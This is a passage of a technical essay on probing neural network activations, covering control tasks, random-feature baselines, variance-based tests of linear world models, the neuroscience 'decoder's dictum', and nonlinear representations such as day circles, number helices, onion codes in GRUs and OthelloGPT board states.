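In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can do by memorising. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 real part-of-speech tags, roughly matching how often each real tag occurs. A word keeps its random tag wherever it appears, so a probe that has memorised the tags in training can use them on held-out sentences. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

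"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" compares two probes on ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. A linear probe on the first layer was 97.2% accurate on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was 97.3% accurate on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. The nonlinear probe's extra 0.1 points on real tags could easily come from memorising.

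Dropout, a common restraint that randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs or units during training, hardly helped. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

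Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that received the same word vectors:

| Activations | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | Nonlinear accuracy | Nonlinear selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Layer 1 seems to represent parts of speech slightly better than layer 2 if we look only at accuracy, and layer 2 seems hardly better than the untrained network. But layer 2 is clearly the best when we measure selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from layer 1, because it is closer to the word vectors, and can then rely on what it has memorised about them.

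Control accuracy may depend on the activations as well as on the probe, because activations that identify words clearly would make any list of random tags easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem. Its method was 74.5% accurate on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes the paper compared. Another experiment in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

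*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but its control tag is always the same. A lookup table is therefore the ideal probe for the control task, so comparing the two tasks accounts for a probe's ability to memorize each word's tag but not for anything else it might learn by itself.

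Control tasks remain a standard baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This is too strong, because the untrained network in the table has a selectivity of 20.6. That network was given trained word vectors, which probably explain much of the linear probe's success, but it had learned nothing about how words combine. A control task only helps to rule out the shortcut it was designed to test for.

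A good control is therefore designed around the likely shortcut in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by estimating an activation's position. One of the controls shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept position as predictive as before but removed any other relationship between activations and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

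### What a random network makes decodable

A probe can also succeed without memorising on a network that has learned nothing. In the two-bit example, two extra units are enough to make XOR linearly decodable. One outputs a + b when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same with −a − b. Their sum is 2 when the bits match and 0 when they differ. The units don't have to be designed for XOR, because a wide enough layer of random nonlinear units will almost always put the four points in general position in three or more dimensions. By Cover's theorem, a linear probe can then fit every labelling of them, including XOR. These four points are the only possible inputs, so the probe is correct on every input.

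Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use a classic result about random features to make the same point for rich inputs and held-out data. Imagine the population of all units that a random layer might contain. Many smooth functions of the input can be written as an average over this population, with each unit multiplied by some coefficient. A layer with d random units is a sample of size d from the population. If the probe gives each unit its coefficient divided by d, the probe's score is a sample average, and it approaches the population average for the same reason that a large opinion poll approaches public opinion. For each input,

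expected squared error ≤ K²R² / d

where K is the largest output a unit can have and R² is the average squared coefficient. The smoother the function, the smaller R can be. Doubling the number of units halves the bound.

The error is small over the whole range of inputs, so testing the probe on held-out data cannot reveal that the network is random. The proof shows that good weights exist, but not that a probe can find them from a limited number of labelled examples.

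How far this matters for networks of realistic size has to be tested. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026), which studies data from nuclear physics detectors, found that probes on untrained networks did substantially better than a naive classifier. Kutluozen and colleagues drew cartoon faces and probed an untrained copy of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. A linear probe recovered the face's position, size and skin colour with an R² above 0.85. (R² is the share of variance a prediction explains, with a maximum of 1.) But for the shape of the eyes and mouth and the colour of the eyes, R² was at most 0.23, against 0.67 to 0.99 for the trained model. At this size, random features make some concepts decodable without training but not others, and finding out which requires a comparison with an untrained copy.

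A defender of the linear criterion can accept all this. If "explicit" only means that one further neuron could read out the concept, then a wide random layer does make it explicit, much as DiCarlo and Cox think the expansion from the retina to V1 may do. But a probe's success in reading the concept doesn't show that the network has learned it or organises its activity around it, and many claims about what models represent include that inference.

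### Testing the representation instead of the probe

To make the stronger claim precise, Kutluozen and colleagues start from the factors that generate the inputs, such as the positions of objects in a scene. They write the activation as

h = Wz + μ + ε

Here z is the list of factors, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and μ is a constant. The remainder ε is uncorrelated with the factors and contains the part of the activations that no linear function of the factors predicts. The network has a *linear world model* of the factors, with residual level σ², if the variance of ε is at most σ² times the variance of Wz. When σ² is zero, the activations equal Wz + μ exactly. Linear decodability requires much less, because the probe can discard ε, however large it is.

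One of three proposed tests, the *reverse R²*, uses a linear function to predict the activations from the factors, instead of the reverse, and measures the share of the activations' total variance that this explains. Suppose two entries of an activation hold two factors and 98 other entries hold unrelated things, all 100 with equal variance. A probe recovers both factors perfectly, but the reverse R² is 2/100.

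Even a perfect arrangement may not reach a reverse R² of 1, because a linear function of r independent factors can account for variation in the activations along at most r directions. The reverse R² therefore can't exceed the share of variance in the r directions where the activations vary most (the leading principal components). Dividing the reverse R² by this maximum makes networks easier to compare.

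*Spectral concentration* measures how closely those leading directions reflect the factors. It rescales the r leading principal components to equal variance, then averages the share of each component's variance that a linear function of the factors explains. In the third test, *transfer*, a probe is trained under one condition, such as one drawing style, and tested under another.

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests in a simulation. They drew two factors at random from a square, turned them into 256 random cosine waves, and fed the waves to a small nonlinear network. They left some copies of the network with random weights and trained others to output the factors through a linear readout, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

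A probe recovered the factors almost perfectly from random networks about 100 units wide or wider, so its accuracy could not distinguish them from trained networks at those widths. The reverse R² did distinguish them. At a width of 1,024, it was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for the one trained with weight decay. The trained network's activations lay on a flat plane, with more than 99% of their variance in two directions, while the random network's lay on a curved, saddle-like surface where the factors were just one of many possible linear readouts.

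A linear probe decoded the factors just as well from the network trained without weight decay, but that network's reverse R² was only 0.78. Weight decay matters because reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so penalising large weights pushes the factors into directions with more variance. The reverse R² therefore depends partly on the training method, even among networks that learned the task equally well. The other two tests also separated trained from random networks less clearly when the networks were wide. At a width of 1,024, the random network's spectral concentration had risen to 0.71, and the random network extrapolated from the centre of the square to its edges almost as well as the trained ones.

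The results for real vision models are mixed. Kutluozen and colleagues built a set of cartoon scenes, SVG-World, with four people and two animals whose positions they controlled, and also used photographs of faces and three standard sets of simple images. The table compares trained DINOv3 with untrained copies (trained / untrained):

| Images | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
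| SVG-World | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

On the cartoon scenes and the faces, training made the factors much more prominent, though they still accounted for no more than about a third of the variance they could have. The other five vision transformers tested on SVG-World also had a higher reverse R² than their untrained copies. But within the DINOv3 family, positions accounted for a smaller share of the variance in the largest model than in the smallest (0.169 against 0.257), even though they could be decoded from it more accurately (a forward R² of 0.914 against 0.855). Larger models may represent more things besides position.

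On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the untrained network has a much higher reverse R² than the trained one. These images show one object on a plain background, so its position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels, and also in the activations of a random network that stays close to the pixels. The raw pixels of 3D Shapes have a reverse R² of 0.84. Two of the six comparisons on the simple image sets changed sign when the researchers coded the factors differently, for example by representing an angle as one number instead of two.

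The transfer test used SVG-World scenes drawn in two styles, underwater and Wild West. Within a style, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 for trained DINOv3 and 0.51 for an untrained copy. Across styles, it fell to 0.65 for the trained model and 0.23 for the untrained copy. Training thus gave DINOv3 some directions for position that don't depend on style. But an untrained copy of CLIP, another vision model, transferred nearly as well as the trained one (0.31 against 0.34).

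Kutluozen and colleagues treat high scores on the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model of the chosen factors. A network with low scores may still have other kinds of structure, such as a factor that it encodes faithfully along a curve.

### Useful features with little variance

The reverse R² and spectral concentration both measure variance, which can be a poor guide to what a network computes. For example, the kind of rescaling that Yao and colleagues described could shrink the third entry of the XOR layer from ab to ab/10 while the next layer compensates. The network would behave exactly as before and a linear probe would still work perfectly, but the reverse R² for "the bits differ" would fall from 1/3 to about 0.005.

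Trained networks develop such differences without deliberate rescaling. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 bits to report two features at once. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd (XOR extended to four bits). The networks learned both perfectly and computed each output from a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so the two features were equally decodable from that layer and had the same role there.

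*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only around 5%. For a single feature, this share is the same as the reverse R².

The network used the hard feature despite its small share. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between activations with and without a feature and added multiples of it to the activations. This flipped the network's answer for that feature on every input, and the other answer stayed the same unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller push than the easy one. But when they kept only the two leading principal components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly and was at chance on the hard one. It stayed at chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four components.

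Part of the bias arises because networks learn easy features first, and these occupy more of the representation space. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap between easy and hard features but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in different ways. It can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and these leave different traces in the activations. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every trace of its inputs, the gap disappeared.

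The direction of the bias varies. Frequent features usually account for more variance than rare ones, and in encoder-decoder networks, features output earlier in a sequence accounted for more than later ones. But in one family of image networks, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although colour is easier to learn. One combination of optimiser and dropout also slightly favoured hard features.

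A low reverse R² is good evidence that a concept doesn't dominate the activations, but poor evidence that the network fails to represent or use it. This matters for rare or complicated concepts, which are the most likely to account for a small share of the variance. Transfer depends less on variance, and Kutluozen and colleagues themselves recommend it for factors that lie along low-variance directions. For showing that a probe has found something the network learned, beating a probe on an untrained copy and transferring to new conditions are more relevant than a large share of variance.

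### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists had a similar argument earlier about brains. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that the "decoder's dictum" is false. This is their name for the principle that if we can decode information from neural activity, we have strong evidence that the activity represents it. They use "representation" to mean an internal state that carries information and has a role in the system because of that information.

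The dictum is supported by the idea that a linear decoder stands in for the brain's own readout. Researchers already distrust nonlinear decoders because these can extract information that the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are "informationally greedy" too. Fitting one means searching for any weighted sum that separates the conditions, and the fitting doesn't require that sum to resemble the one the brain uses. The sum can be a neuron-like operation and still rely on information the brain doesn't use.

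In an example from Kriegeskorte and Douglas, one measurement contains a signal plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best linear decoder subtracts the second from the first, so it gives a large weight to a measurement that, by itself, carries no information about the stimulus.

Most of the evidence in *Decoding the Brain* comes from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing many neurons. The area V5/MT+ specialises in visual motion. Most of its neurons respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of V1's neurons are sensitive to motion at all. If decoding were a good guide to representation, motion should be easier to decode from V5/MT+. Yet Seymour and colleagues, in a 2009 study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+. A likely explanation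 is that V1's overall response varies slightly with the direction of motion, while that of V5/MT+ does not. A decoder can use this variation even if the brain doesn't.

Failure to decode can mislead in the same way. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys show that the anterior face patches, small areas specialised for faces, strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the face's identity from fMRI of the same areas.

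Only part of this objection applies to artificial networks. Both examples depend on the coarseness of fMRI. No neuron receives a voxel as its input, so a downstream neuron couldn't compute a weighted sum of voxels. A probe on a language model reads the exact numbers that the next layer receives, so this part of the objection disappears. The objection that probes are greedy still applies, because the experimenter chooses the probe's weights to predict the labels, not to match the weights inside the network. The probe can therefore rely on information that nothing later in the network uses.

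Some defenders of decoding reply that no careful scientist believes the dictum. Ritchie and colleagues answer with a list of prominent papers that state or strongly imply it, and they quote Kriegeskorte and Kievit's 2013 claim that a property is "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of neurons' activities can read it out.

The motion results also count against a weaker version of the dictum that applies only to the areas where decoding works best, because decoding worked better in the less specialised area.

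Another reply is that if a decoder succeeds on the trials a person gets right and fails on the ones they get wrong, the brain presumably uses the decoded information. In 2007, Williams and colleagues found this pattern in the lateral occipital complex, an object-selective area. The objects' shapes could also be decoded from early visual areas, but there it made no difference whether the person answered correctly. Ritchie and colleagues consider this valuable evidence but not proof. Activity in V1 can predict a person's answer because it influences a later area, and the brain may have to transform the information before acting on it. The same caution applies to Roth and Rust's finding that the linear decoder on IT tended to make the same mistakes as their monkeys.

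The best reply is to give up part of the claim. Kriegeskorte and Douglas take linear decodability to show only that information is explicit. They reserve "represents" for activity whose function is to convey the information to later areas that use it, and they warn that a successful decoder only weakly constrains theories of what the brain computes. This position is reasonable, but it means that decodability tests the format of information, and that other evidence is needed to show that a network represents it.

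Ritchie and colleagues propose to fix this problem by connecting the geometry of neural activity to behaviour through a psychological model of how people make judgements. In one example, Sha and colleagues asked people how similar animals and objects were, and compared the answers with the similarity of the brain's responses. Where the two matched, a single scale of how animate something is explained the responses better than a sharp division between living and non-living things.

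Results from Lampinen and colleagues make this approach look less safe. They made a similar comparison between networks whose tasks they knew. A network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very much like one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to each other. Comparing similarities can therefore miss a feature that a network's behaviour depends on.

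The other example avoids this problem by using distance from a decoder's boundary. Standard models of perception predict that people decide faster when the evidence lies further from their dividing line between two answers. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues measured how far each brain response lay from a linear decoder's boundary, and found that people reacted faster to images whose responses lay further away. This is less likely to be a coincidence than a match in overall accuracy, because the format the decoder assumes also predicts reaction times, which are measured independently. But activity that merely accompanies the signal the brain uses could show the same relationship, and Ritchie and colleagues don't think such results are enough to establish what the activity represents.

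## Concepts arranged nonlinearly

A linear probe can succeed on a concept that the network never learned. The opposite failure would be a concept that the network has learned and relies on, but that no linear probe can find. One clear case would show that linear decodability isn't necessary for representation. Several papers since 2022 have reported "nonlinear" representations, but researchers use that word for three different claims:

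- **The concept is not one direction.** Its values spread over two or more dimensions, so no single line through activation space puts them in order.
- **The concept does not lie flat in a subspace of its own.** (A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent.) Its values may trace a curve that keeps bending into further dimensions, or the concept may share its dimensions with others, so that no subspace belongs to it alone.
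- **No linear reader recovers the concept.** Every choice of weights and threshold makes many mistakes.

Only the last claim contradicts linear decodability, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

### Seven days and two shells

Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced around a circle, in calendar order. Representing the day then takes two dimensions rather than a single direction. A straight line can still separate any group of consecutive days from the rest, but no other group. It can therefore separate the weekend from the weekdays, or any one day from the other six, so seven linear probes, one for each day, can identify the day every time.

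No line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because Tuesday and Thursday lie between them. A linear probe can classify at most five of the seven days correctly, and its AUROC can be at most 0.67. By Cover's formula, a line can produce 44 of the 128 ways of labelling seven days "yes" or "no". These are the 42 labellings in which the "yes" days form a run of one to six consecutive days, plus all "yes" and all "no".

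Concentric shells are even harder for a linear probe. Suppose the "no" activations lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 and the "yes" activations on a circle of radius 2, both centred at zero. The length of an activation then determines its label exactly. But replacing every activation h with −h keeps the labels and reverses the order of the scores, as in the XOR example, so every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. A well-placed line can still cut off a third of the outer circle without touching the inner one, which gives 67% accuracy if the labels are equally common. As the number of dimensions grows, this accuracy falls toward 50%, because a cut that misses the inner shell removes less and less of the outer one.

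The question for each documented case is whether it resembles the days or the shells.

### Days and months in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of this kind in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked for shapes that don't split into simpler parts. In both models, one group held the days of the week in order around a circle, and another held the months. Such shapes seem to be rare, or at least hard to find, and Engels and colleagues don't know why their search didn't find more that they could interpret.

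To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama answered 29. On similar questions about months, they got 125 and 143 out of 144. The researchers then fitted two weighted sums of the activation at the word "Monday" to give the cosine and sine of the day's angle on the circle. They moved the point on the circle to another day's angle and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer did.

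So the circle carries the information these models need for the task, at least in early layers. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 day questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without computing with it.

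None of this is evidence against linear readers. Engels and colleagues used two weighted sums to locate the day on the circle, and they call their features linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Their title is only a claim that one dimension is not always enough.

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested this, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted, in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday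 at around", by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

Uncertainty between two days doesn't put activations in the gap between them on the ring either. As prompts went from "always on Monday" to an even split between two days, the activation moved 21–27% closer to the centre along one day's spoke, rather than around the ring towards the other day. When the researchers steered an early activation around the ring, the response of the model's later layers changed little near each day and quickly in between.

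Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. On this account, each day has its own direction, and the distance along it represents certainty. This is close to what Elhage and colleagues meant by a feature, except that the seven directions share one plane, so the circle looks much less unusual. The conclusion may not apply to continuous concepts such as colour. The step pattern also weakened when the researchers excluded the weekday words from the model's output, so part of it comes from the weekdays being separate words.

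### How a curve can help a linear reader

Two-dimensional plots of these circles leave out part of their shape. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted Mistral's representations of the days and months in three dimensions, and both loops rose and fell along the third. They found similar loops for colours and for dates of the year in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, and a winding curve for the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. The years lay along that curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between year and position.

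Why would a network bend a curve through more dimensions than it needs? Modell and colleagues suggest that bending lets a linear reader compute more functions of the value. Suppose a layer stores a number z between 0 and 1 on a straight line. A linear probe can tell whether z is above 0.5, but not whether it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, because that takes two thresholds. If the layer stores z² as a second entry, the activations lie on a parabola, and the probe with score

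z − z² − 0.24

is positive exactly when z is between 0.4 and 0.6. Each further power of z makes more functions readable.

The days work the same way. Let us give the flat circle a third coordinate that rises and falls three times per week, with a peak at Wednesday:

height = cos(3 × angle from Wednesday)

Wednesday has a height of 1, Monday and Friday have a height of 0.62, and the other four days are at −0.22 or below. A linear probe can now separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest by height alone. Whether a probe could do this in Mistral depends on the exact shape of the bend there.

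So a curved arrangement can be easier for linear readers than a flat one, but it can mislead someone who compares activations by straight-line distance, because a winding curve may bring distant values close together. Modell and colleagues prove that distance *along* the curve is more reliable. It is proportional to the distance between values if the similarity of nearby activations depends only on how far apart their values are. The years 1900 and 1950 would then be 50 times as far apart along the curve as 1900 and 1901, however much the curve bends.

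### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a curve that models use for arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums a + b of whole numbers from 0 to 99, which the three models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. The activations for a number a partly follow a straight line as a grows and partly repeat, with strong periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers therefore modelled the activation as a weighted combination of

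a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line plus one circle gives a helix, like a spiral staircase. With four circles the shape is harder to picture, but Kantamneni and Tegmark still call it a helix.

Circles suit addition because adding numbers means adding angles. In 37 + 48, the last digits 7 and 8 lie at 252 and 288 degrees on the circle of period 10. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, or the digit 5, and the sum is indeed 85. The formula for adding angles,

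cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

multiplies coordinates, so the model needs nonlinear layers to carry it out. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The feedforward parts of layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer.

In the main test, the researchers ran GPT-J on a different problem, inserted their fitted helix for a, and measured how much the score of the right answer to a + b rose. At the best layer, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for its nine leading principal components, and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any arrangement. The helix did worse than the principal components on some other tasks,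 including multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5, so the models may also store numbers in other ways.

A linear probe can read some of this, because the coordinates of the helix are weighted sums of the activation. The straight part gives the size of the number. The wave of period 2 is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so evenness is a single direction. The circle of period 10 lets ten linear probes identify the last digit. But a linear probe on the helix can't pick out the multiples of three. Among 0, 10, 20, ..., 90, only the straight part and the slowest wave change, and their sum can cross a threshold at most three times, while the correct answer switches between "yes" and "no" six times. The rest of the activation may still hold that information in another form.

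The helix shows that a number's value, like the day of the week, isn't represented by a single direction, but a linear decoder can still recover most of the information needed for addition.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

The best case against linear readers comes from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and keep everything they remember in a single activation. Each network had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The networks with 48 to 1,024 entries in their activation all learned to repeat at least 95% of sequences without error.

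We might expect a network to give each position in the sequence its own subspace. The smallest ones seem to use the same directions for every position and to mark the position by magnitude, so that the activation is roughly

h = s₁E(t₁) + s₂E(t₂) + s₃E(t₃) + …

Here E(t) is a vector for token t, and the scales s₁, s₂, s₃ … get smaller along the sequence. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

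Similarly, the decimal number 3.72 stores the sequence 3, 7, 2. We can check whether the first digit is at least 5 with one threshold. But the second digit runs from 0 to 9 again each time the first digit goes up by one, so a single threshold is almost useless for reading it. If all digits are equally likely, using the number as the score gives an AUROC of 0.55 for whether the second digit is at least 5, and 0.505 for the third. To read the second digit, we first identify the 3 and subtract it.

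The researchers tested this account against two linear ones by editing the activation after the network had read the sequence. For the first linear account, they searched for a separate subspace for each position. They then selected each position with a 50% chance, replaced the contents of the selected positions' subspaces with those from another sequence, and checked whether the network repeated the sequence with the matching changes. For the second, each subspace held a pair of neighbouring tokens, and each edit changed only one token. For the onion account, they added the difference between two token vectors, scaled to suit the position. The table gives the share of edits that worked for each network size.

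| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per neighbouring pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled by position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The scaled edit works on the large networks too, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion. The evidence for onions is that the linear edits fail completely on the two smallest sizes. The search method probably didn't cause this failure, since it found separate subspaces in equally small networks that Csordás and colleagues had trained to produce the sequence without receiving their own previous outputs as input.

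Probes gave the same result. On networks with 64 entries, neither a linear probe nor an ordinary nonlinear one could decode the whole sequence at once, but a probe that identified and subtracted one token at a time was almost perfect. The network does much the same when it repeats the sequence. Its output layer takes weighted sums of the activation and picks the strongest token. That token becomes the next input, which lets the network remove it from memory.

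This is a counterexample to the claim that linear decodability is necessary. The activation holds the whole sequence and the network goes on to use all of it, but a linear probe fails to decode it. Every token does become linearly readable just before the network outputs it, and a defender of linear decodability could point to this in reply. But someone who used a linear probe on the activation when the network finished reading would have missed most of what it had stored.

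It isn't clear how often anything similar happens in large language models. An onion code only suits material that the network reads back in a fixed order, and the larger GRUs had room for separate subspaces and used those instead. Csordás and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that language models might learn similar codes because they also have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions.

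### Black and white, mine and yours

OthelloGPT looked like a similar counterexample at first. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the model on 20 million random games, written as lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet only 0.01% of the model's top predictions were illegal moves.

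Li and colleagues then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, hardly better than the 27–29% error on an untrained copy of the network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. On the untrained copy, the nonlinear probe was wrong about 25% of the time, so it wasn't simply working out the board from the list of moves.

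The researchers also changed the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as a different colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

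| Probe | Labels | First layer probed | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours of the discs on the rest at random would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probe was right about as often, at 75%, so it apparently detected which squares had discs but could decode almost nothing about their colours.

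We should expect this if the model stores "mine or yours" and whose turn it is as two separate directions. A disc's colour is then the XOR of the two, which no linear probe can decode. If we looked only at positions where black is to move, "black" and "mine" would mean the same thing, and a linear probe for colour would work as well as the one for "mine". So whether the network counts as representing "black" by this criterion depends on the dataset as well as on the network.

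"Mine or yours" also suits the task. The model always predicts a move for the player whose turn it is, and the rule about trapping discs is the same for both colours. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a replication, points out that a player only needs to know which discs are their own to tell which moves are legal. Its linear probes reached 99.5% accuracy on the same labels.

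Nanda and colleagues also edited the board by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activation. Without an edit, the model's predictions averaged 2.72 errors when compared with the altered board. Li and colleagues' nonlinear method reduced this to 0.12, and adding the vector reduced it to 0.10.

### Did the researchers choose the wrong concept?

The Othello case suggests a reply to any apparent counterexample. The network may store its concepts linearly, and the researchers may have probed for a concept of their own instead of one of the network's. As Elhage and colleagues had noted, whether a representation is linear depends on what we take the features to be.

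Lee and colleagues complain that a defender can dismiss any counterexample. The same complaint applies here, because a defender can always redefine the concept after a linear probe fails. This is a serious problem because some redefinition will always work. For any direction in activation space, we can define a concept as "the activation lies on the positive side of this direction", and a linear probe will read it perfectly.

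The Othello relabelling was more than that, for two reasons. "Mine" and "yours" come from the rules of the game, so anyone can label a board without looking at the network. The relabelling also led to the new, correct prediction that adding a vector would change the model's moves in a specific way. A redefinition that meets both conditions is an ordinary scientific hypothesis that can fail.

One such redefinition did fail. When Csordás and colleagues found no separate subspaces for single tokens, they guessed that the networks were storing neighbouring pairs instead. This explained the networks with 256 entries, where the share of successful edits rose from 0.18 to 0.97, but not the two smallest sizes. A linear account might still work there with another choice of concept, but until someone names one and tests it, the onion explains the results better.

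Behaviours in chat models are harder to judge. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tried to change 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2-7B-Chat by adding a fixed vector to its activations. This worked more reliably when the differences between examples with and without the behaviour pointed in similar directions, and when position along the vector separated the two kinds of example well. Braun concludes that a straight line is often a poor approximation to how the model represents a behaviour. But the results would look much the same if some of the 36 datasets mixed several concepts under one label, each with its own direction, and the experiment can't rule this out without an independent way to define those concepts.

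Even where the reply is right, knowing that the network linearly encodes which discs are "mine" doesn't tell someone which discs are black. To find out, they have to combine "mine" with whose turn it is, which takes a nonlinear decoder, although a very simple one.

### Storing many features and reading them

A linear probe might fail for another reason, even if every feature has a direction. A language model probably needs far more features than its activations have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks store them all through superposition, in which features have directions that overlap slightly. This can work because only a few features are active in any one text.

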